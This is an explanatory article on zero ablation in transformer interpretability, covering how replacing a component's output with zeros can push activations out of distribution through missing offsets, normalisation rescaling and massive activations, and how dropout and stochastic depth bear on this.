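# Zero ablation and out-of-distribution activations in neural networks

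## What does ablating a component measure?

Zero ablation is a way to estimate how much a part of a neural network matters. A researcher runs the trained network, replaces that part's output with zeros, and measures how much the network's behaviour changes. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal computations. It is the simplest of several ablation methods, which differ in what they substitute for the original output. A common objection is that the rest of the network may never have run with zeros in that place, so some of the change may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the part under study.

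In ablation research, a component can be anything whose output researchers can replace, such as a single neuron, an attention head, an MLP block or a whole layer. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. How a transformer combines its components determines the effect of replacing the output of one.

### Components and the residual stream

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At each position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that initially represents the token and its place in the sequence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

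Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Both kinds of component add their output to the stream and leave what is already there in place:

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here z(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP block. Code usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the results. So the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model widely used in interpretability research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so its final stream is the embedding plus 156 contributions,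 144 from heads and 12 from MLP blocks.

A later component works from this sum and has no separate access to its terms. It also does not receive the sum as it stands, because a normalisation layer rescales the stream first. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(z) = G · z / σ(z), where σ(z) = √(mean of the squared entries of z)

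The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. Because σ depends on the whole stream, removing one term from the sum rescales all the other terms that later components receive. Suppose the stream has two entries, (3, 4), and one component supplied all of the 4. With the gain set to 1, RMSNorm gives about (0.85, 1.13). Without that component, the stream is (3, 0) and RMSNorm gives about (1.41, 0). The normalised first entry has grown by two thirds, although its value in the stream is still 3.

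After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities.

### The intervention

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", and on texts of this kind the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Three attention heads in late layers help produce this answer by attending to "Mary" and copying it towards the output. To ablate one of these heads, a researcher runs the model normally up to that head, replaces the head's output with some other vector, and computes everything after it from the altered residual stream, without changing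 the weights.

Ablating a component takes a few lines of code. The procedure in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each component's output by a gate just before it enters the residual stream. Setting the gate to 0 removes the component's contribution at every token position. Testing every head separately takes one evaluation per head, which is 144 evaluations for BERT, an earlier language model, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). That paper credits Michel and colleagues with introducing the method in 2019. They found that most of BERT's heads contributed little to its performance.

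*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes ablation in terms of causal inference. Overwriting a component A with a value ã is an intervention, do(A = ã), which cuts A off from its usual causes. Ordinary ablation measures the component's total effect, which is the change in the output when all later layers respond to the intervention. The direct effect is the change when every other component is held at its original output, so that only A's own contribution to the final sum changes.

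When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, later layers changed their output and partly compensated, an effect called self-repair. The effect was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored roughly 70% of the reduction in the logit of the model's preferred token.

### The ablation loss gap

To turn the comparison into a number, one needs a measure of how well the network does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the ablation loss gap as the performance measure of the ablated network minus that of the intact one, where performance is a loss, so that higher is worse. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the ablated predictions, averaged over inputs:

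Δ = average over x of Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

In this formula, p(y) is the probability that the intact network gives to the next token y, q(y) is the probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the ablation leaves every probability unchanged and grows as the predictions become more different. If the intact network gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the ablated network gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

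This score compares the ablated network's predictions with the intact network's, whether or not those are correct. Many studies compare with the correct answer instead and report a rise in loss or a fall in accuracy. Wang and colleagues use the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's and averages 3.56 in the intact model. The two kinds of comparison can give conflicting results. A network may give up some performance on one task to do better on others, and removing a component can then improve its answers on that task, which makes the gap measured against correct answers negative. The KL score is never negative, and it counts any change from the original behaviour as damage, even an improvement. Li and Janson prefer it partly for this reason, since they want to explain the behaviour the model has, and partly because a full set of predicted probabilities holds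 much more information than a single correct token.

### What to put in place of the output

The procedure leaves open which value should replace the original output. McGrath and colleagues set out the main options in an appendix. In slightly simpler notation, with A(x) for the component's output on input x, they are:

- **Zero ablation:** ã = 0.
- **Mean ablation:** ã = E[A(X′)], the average output of the component over inputs X′ from a reference distribution.
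- **Resample ablation:** ã = A(x′), the output of the component on one input x′, drawn at random from the reference distribution.

The reference distribution is the set of inputs from which the researcher takes means or replacement values, such as other sentences built on the same template. McGrath and colleagues also list a noise method, which uses the component's output on an input perturbed by random noise.

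Mean and resample ablation both involve an average, but they take it at different points. Mean ablation averages the activations first, then runs the network once per input with that average. Resample ablation runs the network repeatedly, each time with an activation from a real input, and averages the effects. The two results can differ a good deal in a nonlinear network. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found substantial variation between replacements, so resampling needs a fair number of draws.

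*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant part and a varying part, A(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the mean over the reference distribution. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), the part that depends on the input, while zero ablation removes μ as well. Resample ablation keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with the δ of another input. If a head has a large mean, zero ablation removes a large vector that was the same for every input and so carried no information about any particular one.

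In the same appendix, McGrath and colleagues write that zero ablation is the easiest method to implement, but is "typically out-of-distribution" unless the network was trained with some kind of layer dropout or stochastic depth, which switch off parts of the network at random during training. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) described a training method that sets randomly chosen individual activations to zero. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) introduced stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen whole residual blocks. Layer dropout applies the same idea to transformers. Unlike most other networks, a network trained with layer dropout or stochastic depth has already run with whole outputs missing.

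McGrath and colleagues make the claim in passing, without a measurement to support it. Their own experiments use resample ablation on a model trained without dropout. Similar warnings are common. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write that zero ablation can take a model far from its usual activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments, but its appendix calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats the experiments with mean ablation. An arbitrary value is not necessarily out of distribution, though, because a value that nothing marks as neutral can still occur regularly in normal operation.

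### Out of distribution in two senses

"Out of distribution" usually describes inputs, such as an X-ray given to a classifier of holiday photographs. An internal activation is out of distribution if it is unlike the activations that occur when the intact network runs on its ordinary inputs. It can also be compared with the activations that occurred during training, which gives a different answer for some networks. Stochastic depth randomly switches off blocks during training but leaves them all on afterwards, so a block output of exactly zero would be unusual in ordinary use but not in training. The claim by McGrath and colleagues depends on the comparison with training.

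A further ambiguity matters more for comparing the methods. We can ask whether a value ever occurs at the component, or whether it ever occurs there together with the values that the other components have at that moment. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example that separates the two questions. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Both coordinates are values that occur naturally, but the network never produces them together.

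Resample ablation does something similar with whole components. McGrath and colleagues think it is probably the most principled method because every replacement is a naturally occurring set of activations. That is true of the component alone, but the other components are still responding to the original input, while the replacement comes from a different one. Li and Janson argue that almost any intervention is out of distribution when activations are considered jointly, since a neuron's value can typically be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. If they are right, being jointly out of distribution does not distinguish zero ablation from the alternatives. The specific objection to zero ablation must then be that zero is outside the component's own distribution, or that it is further from normal operation than the alternatives are.

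An unusual activation also isn't always harmful. Grant and colleagues point to changes that the next weight matrix cancels. If W(h + v) = Wh, adding v to the activation h does not change W's output. They call these changes harmless, at least for claims about the computation as a whole, and contrast them with "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that stay inactive in normal operation. Showing that zero is out of distribution is therefore a reason to suspect an ablation result, but how much of the measured damage it explains has to be tested separately.

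### The inference at stake

Researchers who ablate a component usually want to conclude that it was important because the loss rose when they removed it. This follows only if the rise comes from what they removed and not from what they put in its place. Li and Janson call the first source of damage "deletion" and the second "spoofing", and propose a method called optimal ablation to keep spoofing small.

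A head that adds the same vector to the stream on every input carries no information about the text. But later layers were trained with that vector always present, so zeroing it could disrupt them badly. If so, zero ablation would give the head a high score, while mean ablation would give it a score of exactly zero. Real heads fall somewhere between this case and a head whose mean output is negligible, and where a given head falls can't be determined from its zero-ablation score alone.

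Published ablation results often come with the caveat that zeroing a component gives later layers out-of-distribution inputs. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), a study of a small transformer with four layers of four heads, includes this caveat and leaves other replacements to future work. In one setting, zeroing one first-layer head midway through a transition in training raised the loss by 1.41 nats, while before the transition no head had an effect above 0.02. This difference is strong evidence that something about the head changed, but weaker evidence about how much of the model's computation runs through it.

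Other research relies on this inference. Circuit studies use ablation both to find a small set of components that accounts for one behaviour and to test that set. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads and checked them by ablating the heads outside the set. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, note that attribution and the evaluation of unlearning also rely on the inference. Unlearning means making a model lose some knowledge or skill, and an auditor who uses ablation to locate that knowledge may place it in the wrong component if the damage came from the replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues stress that self-repair can cause the opposite error by making an important component look dispensable.

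Pruning, which removes components to make a network smaller, is a partial exception. Permanently deleting a head removes its mean output as well as the information it carries, so the zero-ablation score measures the network's loss after the deletion if nothing else changes. But Li and Janson note that some pruning methods replace the deleted output with a trained constant. With such a method, a component with a high zero-ablation score may still be removable with little increase in loss.

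## Why is a zero output unfamiliar to a trained network?

A trained constant can replace a pruned component because part of what the component adds to the residual stream may be the same on every input. The later layers were trained with that part present.

### The average output as a fixed offset

Zero is an ordinary value for a component only if the component outputs roughly zero on a fair share of inputs. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, one from each position it can attend to, and the softmax function makes the weights add up to 1. This average is close to zero only if the vectors are short or cancel each other out. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes how trained heads produce outputs near zero with attention sinks. Such a head puts most of its weight on one uninformative token, often the first, whose value vector is very short. Zero is then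 close to a normal output for that head, but this does not hold for heads in general. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever it is inactive, but it never outputs a negative number, so its average output is positive unless it never activates.

A nonzero average matters because later layers can use it as a constant. Take the component's output as its mean μ plus its varying part δ, and write r for everything else in the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, a later linear layer with weights W and bias b computes:

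W(r + μ + δ) + b = W(r + δ) + (Wμ + b)

The second bracket is the same for every input. The prediction loss depends only on the sum Wμ + b, so training can store a constant that the later layer needs in either term. Some models have only the first term. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, write the feed-forward (MLP) block of the LLaMA models with three weight matrices and no bias vector, so any constant must arrive with the block's input. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, note that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a bias term. After zero ablation the later layer has only b, which may be far from the constant it had during training.

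A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes ReLU(c + s − 5). The component under study supplies c, which is 4.9 or 5.1 with equal probability. Another component supplies s, which is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The −5 cancels the average of c, so the output is always within 0.1 of s. The table gives the output in all four cases, for the intact network and with c replaced.

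| c | s | Intact | c set to 0 | c set to its mean, 5 | c swapped for its other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

We can measure the damage as the mean squared change in the unit's output:

- Zero ablation: (0² + 0.9² + 0.1² + 1.1²) / 4 = 2.03 / 4 = 0.5075.
- Mean ablation: (0² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.03 / 4 = 0.0075.
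- Resample ablation: half of the draws return the value c already had and change nothing. The other half swap it, which gives (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.025. The average over all draws is 0.0125.

With c set to zero, the unit's input is −5 or −4, so it outputs zero for either value of s. This unit therefore stops transmitting s, although the component under study never carried it. The damage is almost 68 times as large as under mean ablation, and nearly all of it comes from the missing offset. If c had been exactly 5 on every input, and so carried no information, the damage would still have been 0.5 under zero ablation and 0 under the other two methods.

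Zeroing an input can also make a unit's output too large. A unit that computes ReLU(s − c + 5) has the same kind of threshold with the sign of c reversed. Zeroing c raises its output from between 0 and 1.1 to 5 or 6, a mean squared change of about 24.8. The output still depends on s, but downstream units receive a value several times larger than any they received before. The example depends on c having a mean that is large compared with its variation. If c were −0.1 or 0.1 and the threshold were 0, the mean of c would be zero, and zero ablation and mean ablation would agree exactly.

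### Rescaling by the normalisation layer

Even if no later unit uses the offset, removing it changes how the next normalisation layer scales the rest of the residual stream. RMSNorm gives its output a fixed length before applying the learned gain, so the size of the change depends on how much of the stream's length the offset supplied.

Suppose a component always adds the same vector of length 8, orthogonal to the rest of the stream, which has length 6. The total length is √(8² + 6²) = 10. After normalisation, the rest of the stream accounts for 6/10 of the length in the intact network and all of it when the component is zeroed. Normalisation therefore makes the rest of the stream larger by a factor of 10/6, or about 1.67, when the component is zeroed. In general, if the component has length a and the rest of the stream is orthogonal to it with length b, the factor is √(1 + a²/b²). If a is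 a tenth of b, the rest of the stream grows by only half a percent, so this mechanism matters mainly for components that make up a large share of the stream.

A larger scale affects the network's output because most of the later computation is nonlinear. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, both computed from the normalised stream. If both grow by a factor of 1.67, the score grows by a factor of about 2.8, and the softmax concentrates the head's attention on fewer tokens. At the last layer, the same rescaling multiplies the logits that the remainder produces. If two tokens differ by 2 logits and are the only serious candidates, the network gives the better one a probability of 88%. Rescaling raises the difference to 3.3 logits and the probability to 97%, although the evidence for the prediction is unchanged. Mean ablation of this component would change nothing, because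 its output always equals its mean.

Removing a component can also scale the other contributions by a factor smaller than 1, because some components write vectors that point against what is already in the stream. If a component cancels half of the stream's content, removing it doubles the stream's length, and the normalisation layer then shrinks every other contribution to half its former size.

Whether a study detects this rescaling depends on what it measures. McGrath and colleagues note that the logits are a linear function of the layers' outputs only while the scale factor σ of the final RMSNorm stays constant. They compute a layer's direct effect with σ fixed at its value in the intact run, which excludes the rescaling. Their measure of the total effect lets σ change, so it includes the rescaling along with every other consequence of the intervention.

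### Massive activations

Both mechanisms appear in an extreme form in a few activations of many language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found individual entries of the residual stream thousands of times larger than the typical entry. They loosely define a massive activation as an entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries they display for a short sentence meet this definition. The largest is 2,622, and the median is 0.2. The model's massive activations always occur in the same two of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

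The values of these activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and in LLaMA2-13B the largest averages −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore suspected that the activations work as biases, and tested this by overwriting them once, in the layer where they first appear. They then measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) and accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

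In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity, meaning a number too large to represent. Average accuracy fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, roughly the level of guessing. Setting the same entries to their mean values left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 4.88 with the activations intact, 5,729 with zeros and 4.88 with means. As a control, zeroing an equal number of entries of ordinary size caused no drop in performance. CLIP ViT-L, an image model, also lost much of its accuracy with zeros and almost none with means.

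This is the clearest case of the fixed-offset mechanism, because the mean-value test shows that the entries carried almost no information the model needed. In Li and Janson's terms, deletion explains almost none of the damage. The test differs slightly from the ablation in circuit studies because it overwrites entries of the residual stream rather than a component's output. But a single early block often produces these entries, so zeroing that block's output would remove them too.

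The damage probably arises through both normalisation and attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues show that the massive activations almost completely determine the denominator of the normalisation step at the affected tokens. Two entries of 2,557 and 1,507 in a vector of 4,096 dimensions give a root mean square of at least 46, so an ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004. If the other entries have a root mean square of 0.5, zeroing the two large ones makes the same entry come out at 0.4, almost a hundred times larger. In the intact model, the normalised vector is nearly the same for every affected token, and many heads attend mainly to these tokens. The heads copy an almost identical vector from them to every later position, and this vector acts as a bias in the attention output. Zeroing the large entries removes that bias from every later layer at once.

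Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the intervention on a wider range of models and found that not all of them collapse. The table gives some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
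| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the activations with their mean is harmless in every row, while replacing them with zero ranges from harmless to catastrophic. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Activations in the Gemma 3 family can exceed the limit of a common 16-bit number format (about 65,500), yet zeroing them in Gemma-3-12B barely matters. Owen and colleagues noticed a weak pattern in which the damage tends to be worse when the large values appear suddenly in the first few layers, stay nearly constant and vanish suddenly at the end. They also name exceptions and say that they have no clear indicator. The damage from zeroing a component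 depends on how later layers use its offset as well as on the offset's size.

Owen and colleagues averaged only the massive activations, using separate means for the first token and for other tokens because the two groups differ greatly in scale. Averaging the same dimension over every token of a long text would have given a value much closer to zero, because so few tokens have large values there. The section *What does mean ablation repair, and where does it fail?* discusses such cases further.

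### Where the large values come from, and whether they persist

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the large values in the Llama and Qwen models to particular blocks. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the stream. The blocks in between add very little in those dimensions, so the values persist until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer writes the values and that of the second-to-last layer removes them.

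This life cycle suggests that zero ablation can go wrong in two ways. Zeroing the early block removes the offset that the rest of the network normally receives. If the late block is zeroed instead, the offset stays in the residual stream, and the final normalisation would then shrink everything else at the affected tokens to almost nothing.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the early feed-forward block as an amplifier for one direction. When its normalised input points in that direction, the output grows with the square of their alignment. The first token of a text almost always triggers this amplification because it can attend only to itself. The attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns it towards the amplified direction. Over 98% of vocabulary items produce massive activations when placed first, but they rarely do so elsewhere.

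Mao and colleagues agree that an early feed-forward block is responsible but dispute how it amplifies. The 2026 account assumes that a nonlinear function inside the block leaves its input almost unchanged, which they found approximately true in only one of six models. They attribute the effect to a single input channel instead. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, channel 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while every other channel stayed below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared in the output if they moved the vector's largest entry into channel 894, but not if they moved it into either of two other channels. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer and links this to the layer's normalisation and weights.

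The models also differ in which token carries the values. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B it is the first full stop, or the special start token if the text begins with one. Adding or omitting the start token can therefore change which positions a zero ablation disturbs most.

Sun, Chen and colleagues think training produces massive activations because models need a constant in the attention computation and build one from whatever is available. They trained small GPT-2 models with an extra learned key and value vector in each head, which supply such a constant directly. These models performed as well as the standard one without developing massive activations. Simpler changes, such as adding only a learned constant to each head's output, did not prevent massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds a possible cause in the training process. When many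 later positions attend to the same token, their gradients all flow back through it, and this concentration may drive up its activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several design choices by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The largest activation reached 3,818 with the usual design, which normalises each block's input. Normalising each block's output as well reduced it to 520, and replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately reduced it to 153. Perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1. Turning off weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the maximum above 12,000. So two models that predict text about equally well can have offsets of very different sizes, and zeroing the component that supplies the offset could damage one much more than the other.

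In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. The gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), it also reduced the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* finds the same tendency in Pythia-410M and a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gate gives a head a direct way to output almost nothing, so a zero output may be less unusual for gated heads.

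Massive activations are still common in recent models with public weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and Mao and colleagues found them in LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. But Owen and colleagues found none that met the usual definition in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. OpenAI's gpt-oss gives each attention head a learned sink logit, which allows the head's attention weights on tokens to sum to less than one. This may not be enough to remove massive activations, because they still developed in GPT-2 when Sun, Chen and colleagues tried a related design with the logit fixed at zero.

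### How the shifts add up

So far each mechanism concerns the first layer that reads the altered stream. That layer then writes an altered output of its own, and the layers after it receive both changes. If Δ(l) is the difference between the ablated and the intact stream before block l, and F is the function the block computes, then:

Δ(l+1) = Δ(l) + [F(z(l) + Δ(l)) − F(z(l))]

The term in brackets is the block's reaction to the shift. If each block adds a tenth of the shift in the same direction, the shift grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, over 20 blocks. If each block instead subtracts a tenth, only about 12% of the shift remains. The formula doesn't determine which will happen, and a real network can amplify the shift in some directions and shrink it in others.

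The best evidence against runaway growth comes from McGrath and colleagues. After they ablated an attention layer, one later attention layer increased its contribution to the preferred token's logit, while the contributions of other attention layers stayed almost the same. Many later MLP blocks also lowered that logit less than usual. These changes were mostly local and counteracted the damage. But the researchers used resample ablation, which supplies an output of ordinary size with its usual offset, and they looked at the effect on a single logit, so their results don't show that a network would limit the shift from a zero output equally well. The LLaMA2 results suggest that it sometimes would not, since overwriting a handful of numbers in layer 2 ruined the output 30 layers later.

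Zeroing many components at once can shift the stream much further than zeroing one, because it removes the sum of their means. Testing the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small by zeroing all the other heads would remove 118 means. If each mean has length 1, the total shift has a length of about 11 (√118) when they point in unrelated directions and 118 when they all point the same way. Zeroing any one of these heads might therefore do little damage, while zeroing all of them moves the stream far from anything it was in training. Mean ablation avoids this shift, however many heads it replaces, because it leaves the sum of the means in place.

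García-Carrasco and colleagues report that simply pruning every component outside a known circuit gives "disastrous results". They don't break down the cause, which could include lost information as well as missing offsets. Their method removes components one at a time, starting from the last layer. After each trial removal, it measures how much further the predictions have moved from the original model's, and it makes the removal permanent only if the increase is below a threshold. Each test runs on the already pruned network, so the method accounts for the accumulated shift.

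*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* addresses this problem by comparing a whole circuit with a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani zero each in turn and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence for the circuit. This removes the general damage from zeroing if both sets shift the residual stream by a similar amount, but the shifts may differ if the circuit contains a block with an unusually large mean output.

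Missing offsets might explain one of the paper's findings. Zeroing the circuit for one task reduced accuracy on other tasks almost as much as zeroing those tasks' own circuits did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. If these include the block that writes the massive activations, zeroing them would harm every task. However, the paper's conclusions also held under mean ablation, so missing offsets are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

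### Why training gives no protection

Ordinary training does not prepare a network to work with a component missing, although a network could in principle do so. Each gradient step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss computed from activations that occurred in a forward pass. If a component's output is never near zero during training, the loss does not depend on how later layers respond to a zero output.

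Suppose the unit from the worked example, ReLU(c + s − 5), were replaced by one that computes ReLU(max(c, 4.9) + s − 5). On every training input c is either 4.9 or 5.1, so the two units give identical outputs and the same training loss. When a researcher sets c to zero, the second unit uses 4.9 instead and still passes s on. The mean squared change in its output is then 0.0125, against 0.5075 for the original unit. Zero ablation would therefore make the same component look about 40 times more important in the network with the original unit.

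Small outputs occur very early in training, because networks usually start with small random weights. But the later layers' weights then change, and nothing in the rest of training preserves whatever those layers learned about small inputs. Stochastic depth and layer dropout are exceptions, because they train the network with some layer outputs missing.

A network can withstand ablation even if training never penalized it for failing to do so. McGrath and colleagues were surprised that self-repair made their model, trained without dropout, robust to damage it would never meet in use. They conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, so the network benefits from being able to compensate.

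## Does training with dropout or stochastic depth make zeros familiar?

Training with dropout or stochastic depth may make a later zero ablation familiar, depending on which parts of the network were removed during training. For example, a network may have run thousands of times with single activations or whole blocks missing, but never without a particular attention head.

### How dropout works

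Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, describe the usual procedure. For each training example, the algorithm does the following:

1. It decides at random, separately for every unit except the output, whether to keep the unit (with probability p) or drop it (with probability 1 − p).
2. It sets the output of every dropped unit to 0 and multiplies the output of every kept unit by 1/p.
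3. It computes the loss and the weight update on this reduced network, then restores the dropped units.

After training, all units stay on. Some versions of dropout don't rescale the kept units during training but scale the weights down at prediction time, as Srivastava and colleagues did in the original dropout paper.

The rescaling keeps each unit's average output the same. With a keep probability of p = 0.9, an activation of 9 becomes 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, which averages 9. Dropout therefore adds noise with a mean of zero. Later layers still receive the usual offset from each component, plus this noise, so training with dropout doesn't prepare them for losing the offset. Dropout also increases the average squared length of the component's output rather than shrinking it, by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in this example.

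### How stochastic depth and layer dropout work

Stochastic depth needs a network with skip connections, such as a residual network (ResNet), an image model in which each block adds its output to its input. For every mini-batch, Huang and colleagues draw a number b(l) for each block l, which is 1 if the block runs and 0 if it does not. With H for the activations and f for the block's function, the update is:

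H(l) = ReLU( b(l) · f(H(l−1)) + H(l−1) )

If b(l) is 0, the block passes its input on unchanged. The ReLU makes no difference in that case, because the input is never negative in these networks. The probability that a block runs falls in a straight line with depth:

p(l) = 1 − (l/L) · (1 − p(L))

Here L is the number of blocks and p(L) is the last block's survival probability, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.5. They wanted early blocks to run more reliably because these extract low-level features that later blocks use. In their 54-block network, the first block runs in 99% of passes, the middle one in 75% and the last one in 50%. About 40 blocks run in an average pass.

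At test time every block runs, but the network multiplies each block's output by its survival probability, p(l). The last block therefore always contributes half of its output, whereas in training it contributed either all of it or none. Multiplying the 54 survival probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 20 million that all blocks run in the same training mini-batch. Training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, took about 176,000 mini-batches, so the complete network almost certainly never ran during training. Running such a network with a block missing is therefore closer to its training conditions than running it with every block.

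Huang and colleagues introduced stochastic depth to make very deep networks faster and easier to train. It also reduced test error on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%, while ordinary dropout gave practically no improvement on such networks.

LayerDrop, which Angela Fan, Edouard Grave and Armand Joulin proposed in 2019, skips randomly chosen transformer layers during training so that users can later remove layers without retraining. LayerSkip, a 2024 method from Meta, skips later layers more often than early ones during training and trains the model to make predictions from its early layers. Skipping a layer removes its attention heads and MLP block together, so it doesn't train the rest of the layer to work without one of its heads.

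### The removed unit and the ablated unit

A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each position. If training applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 directly to these numbers, an average of 6.4 of them would be zero in each pass. The probability that all 64 are zero would be 0.1⁶⁴, or 10⁻⁶⁴, and even the probability that half of them are zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. Training would therefore often set each individual number to zero, but almost never the head's whole output. If training instead skips a layer in 20% of passes, the network regularly runs without any of that layer's output.

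But GPT-2 doesn't apply dropout to these 64 numbers. The widely used Hugging Face implementation applies it to the embeddings, the attention weights, and the vectors that attention layers and MLP blocks add to the residual stream, each at a default rate of 0.1. The vector from an attention layer is already the sum over its 12 heads, so dropping some of its 768 entries affects all heads at once.

Dropout on the attention weights acts on each head separately, zeroing individual weights between a position and the tokens it attends to. At a position that can attend to n tokens, the head's output is exactly zero only if all n weights are dropped. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the probability of this is 0.1ⁿ, which is 10% at the first position and one in ten billion at the tenth.

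Attention dropout can remove almost all of a head's output if the head attends mainly to one token. Suppose one of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small puts 90% of its attention on "Mary". A dropout rate of 0.1 would zero that attention weight in one pass out of ten, leaving only the small contribution from the other tokens. Training would then have favored later heads that still worked despite the loss. A head that spreads its attention over a hundred tokens would almost never lose most of its output this way. If GPT-2 was trained with these settings, near-zero outputs were much more common during training for some heads than for others. But researchers usually zero a head at every position at once, while dropout zeroes attention weights independently at each position.

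### Which language models use dropout

Most large language models are trained without dropout, so the question hardly arises for them. Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of data it is trained on repeatedly, but large models are trained on most of their text only about once. Google pretrained PaLM without dropout, and EleutherAI did the same with its Pythia models, but Meta used a dropout rate of 0.1 for OPT. The public configuration files of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 set attention dropout to 0, but such files don't document how the developers trained the models.

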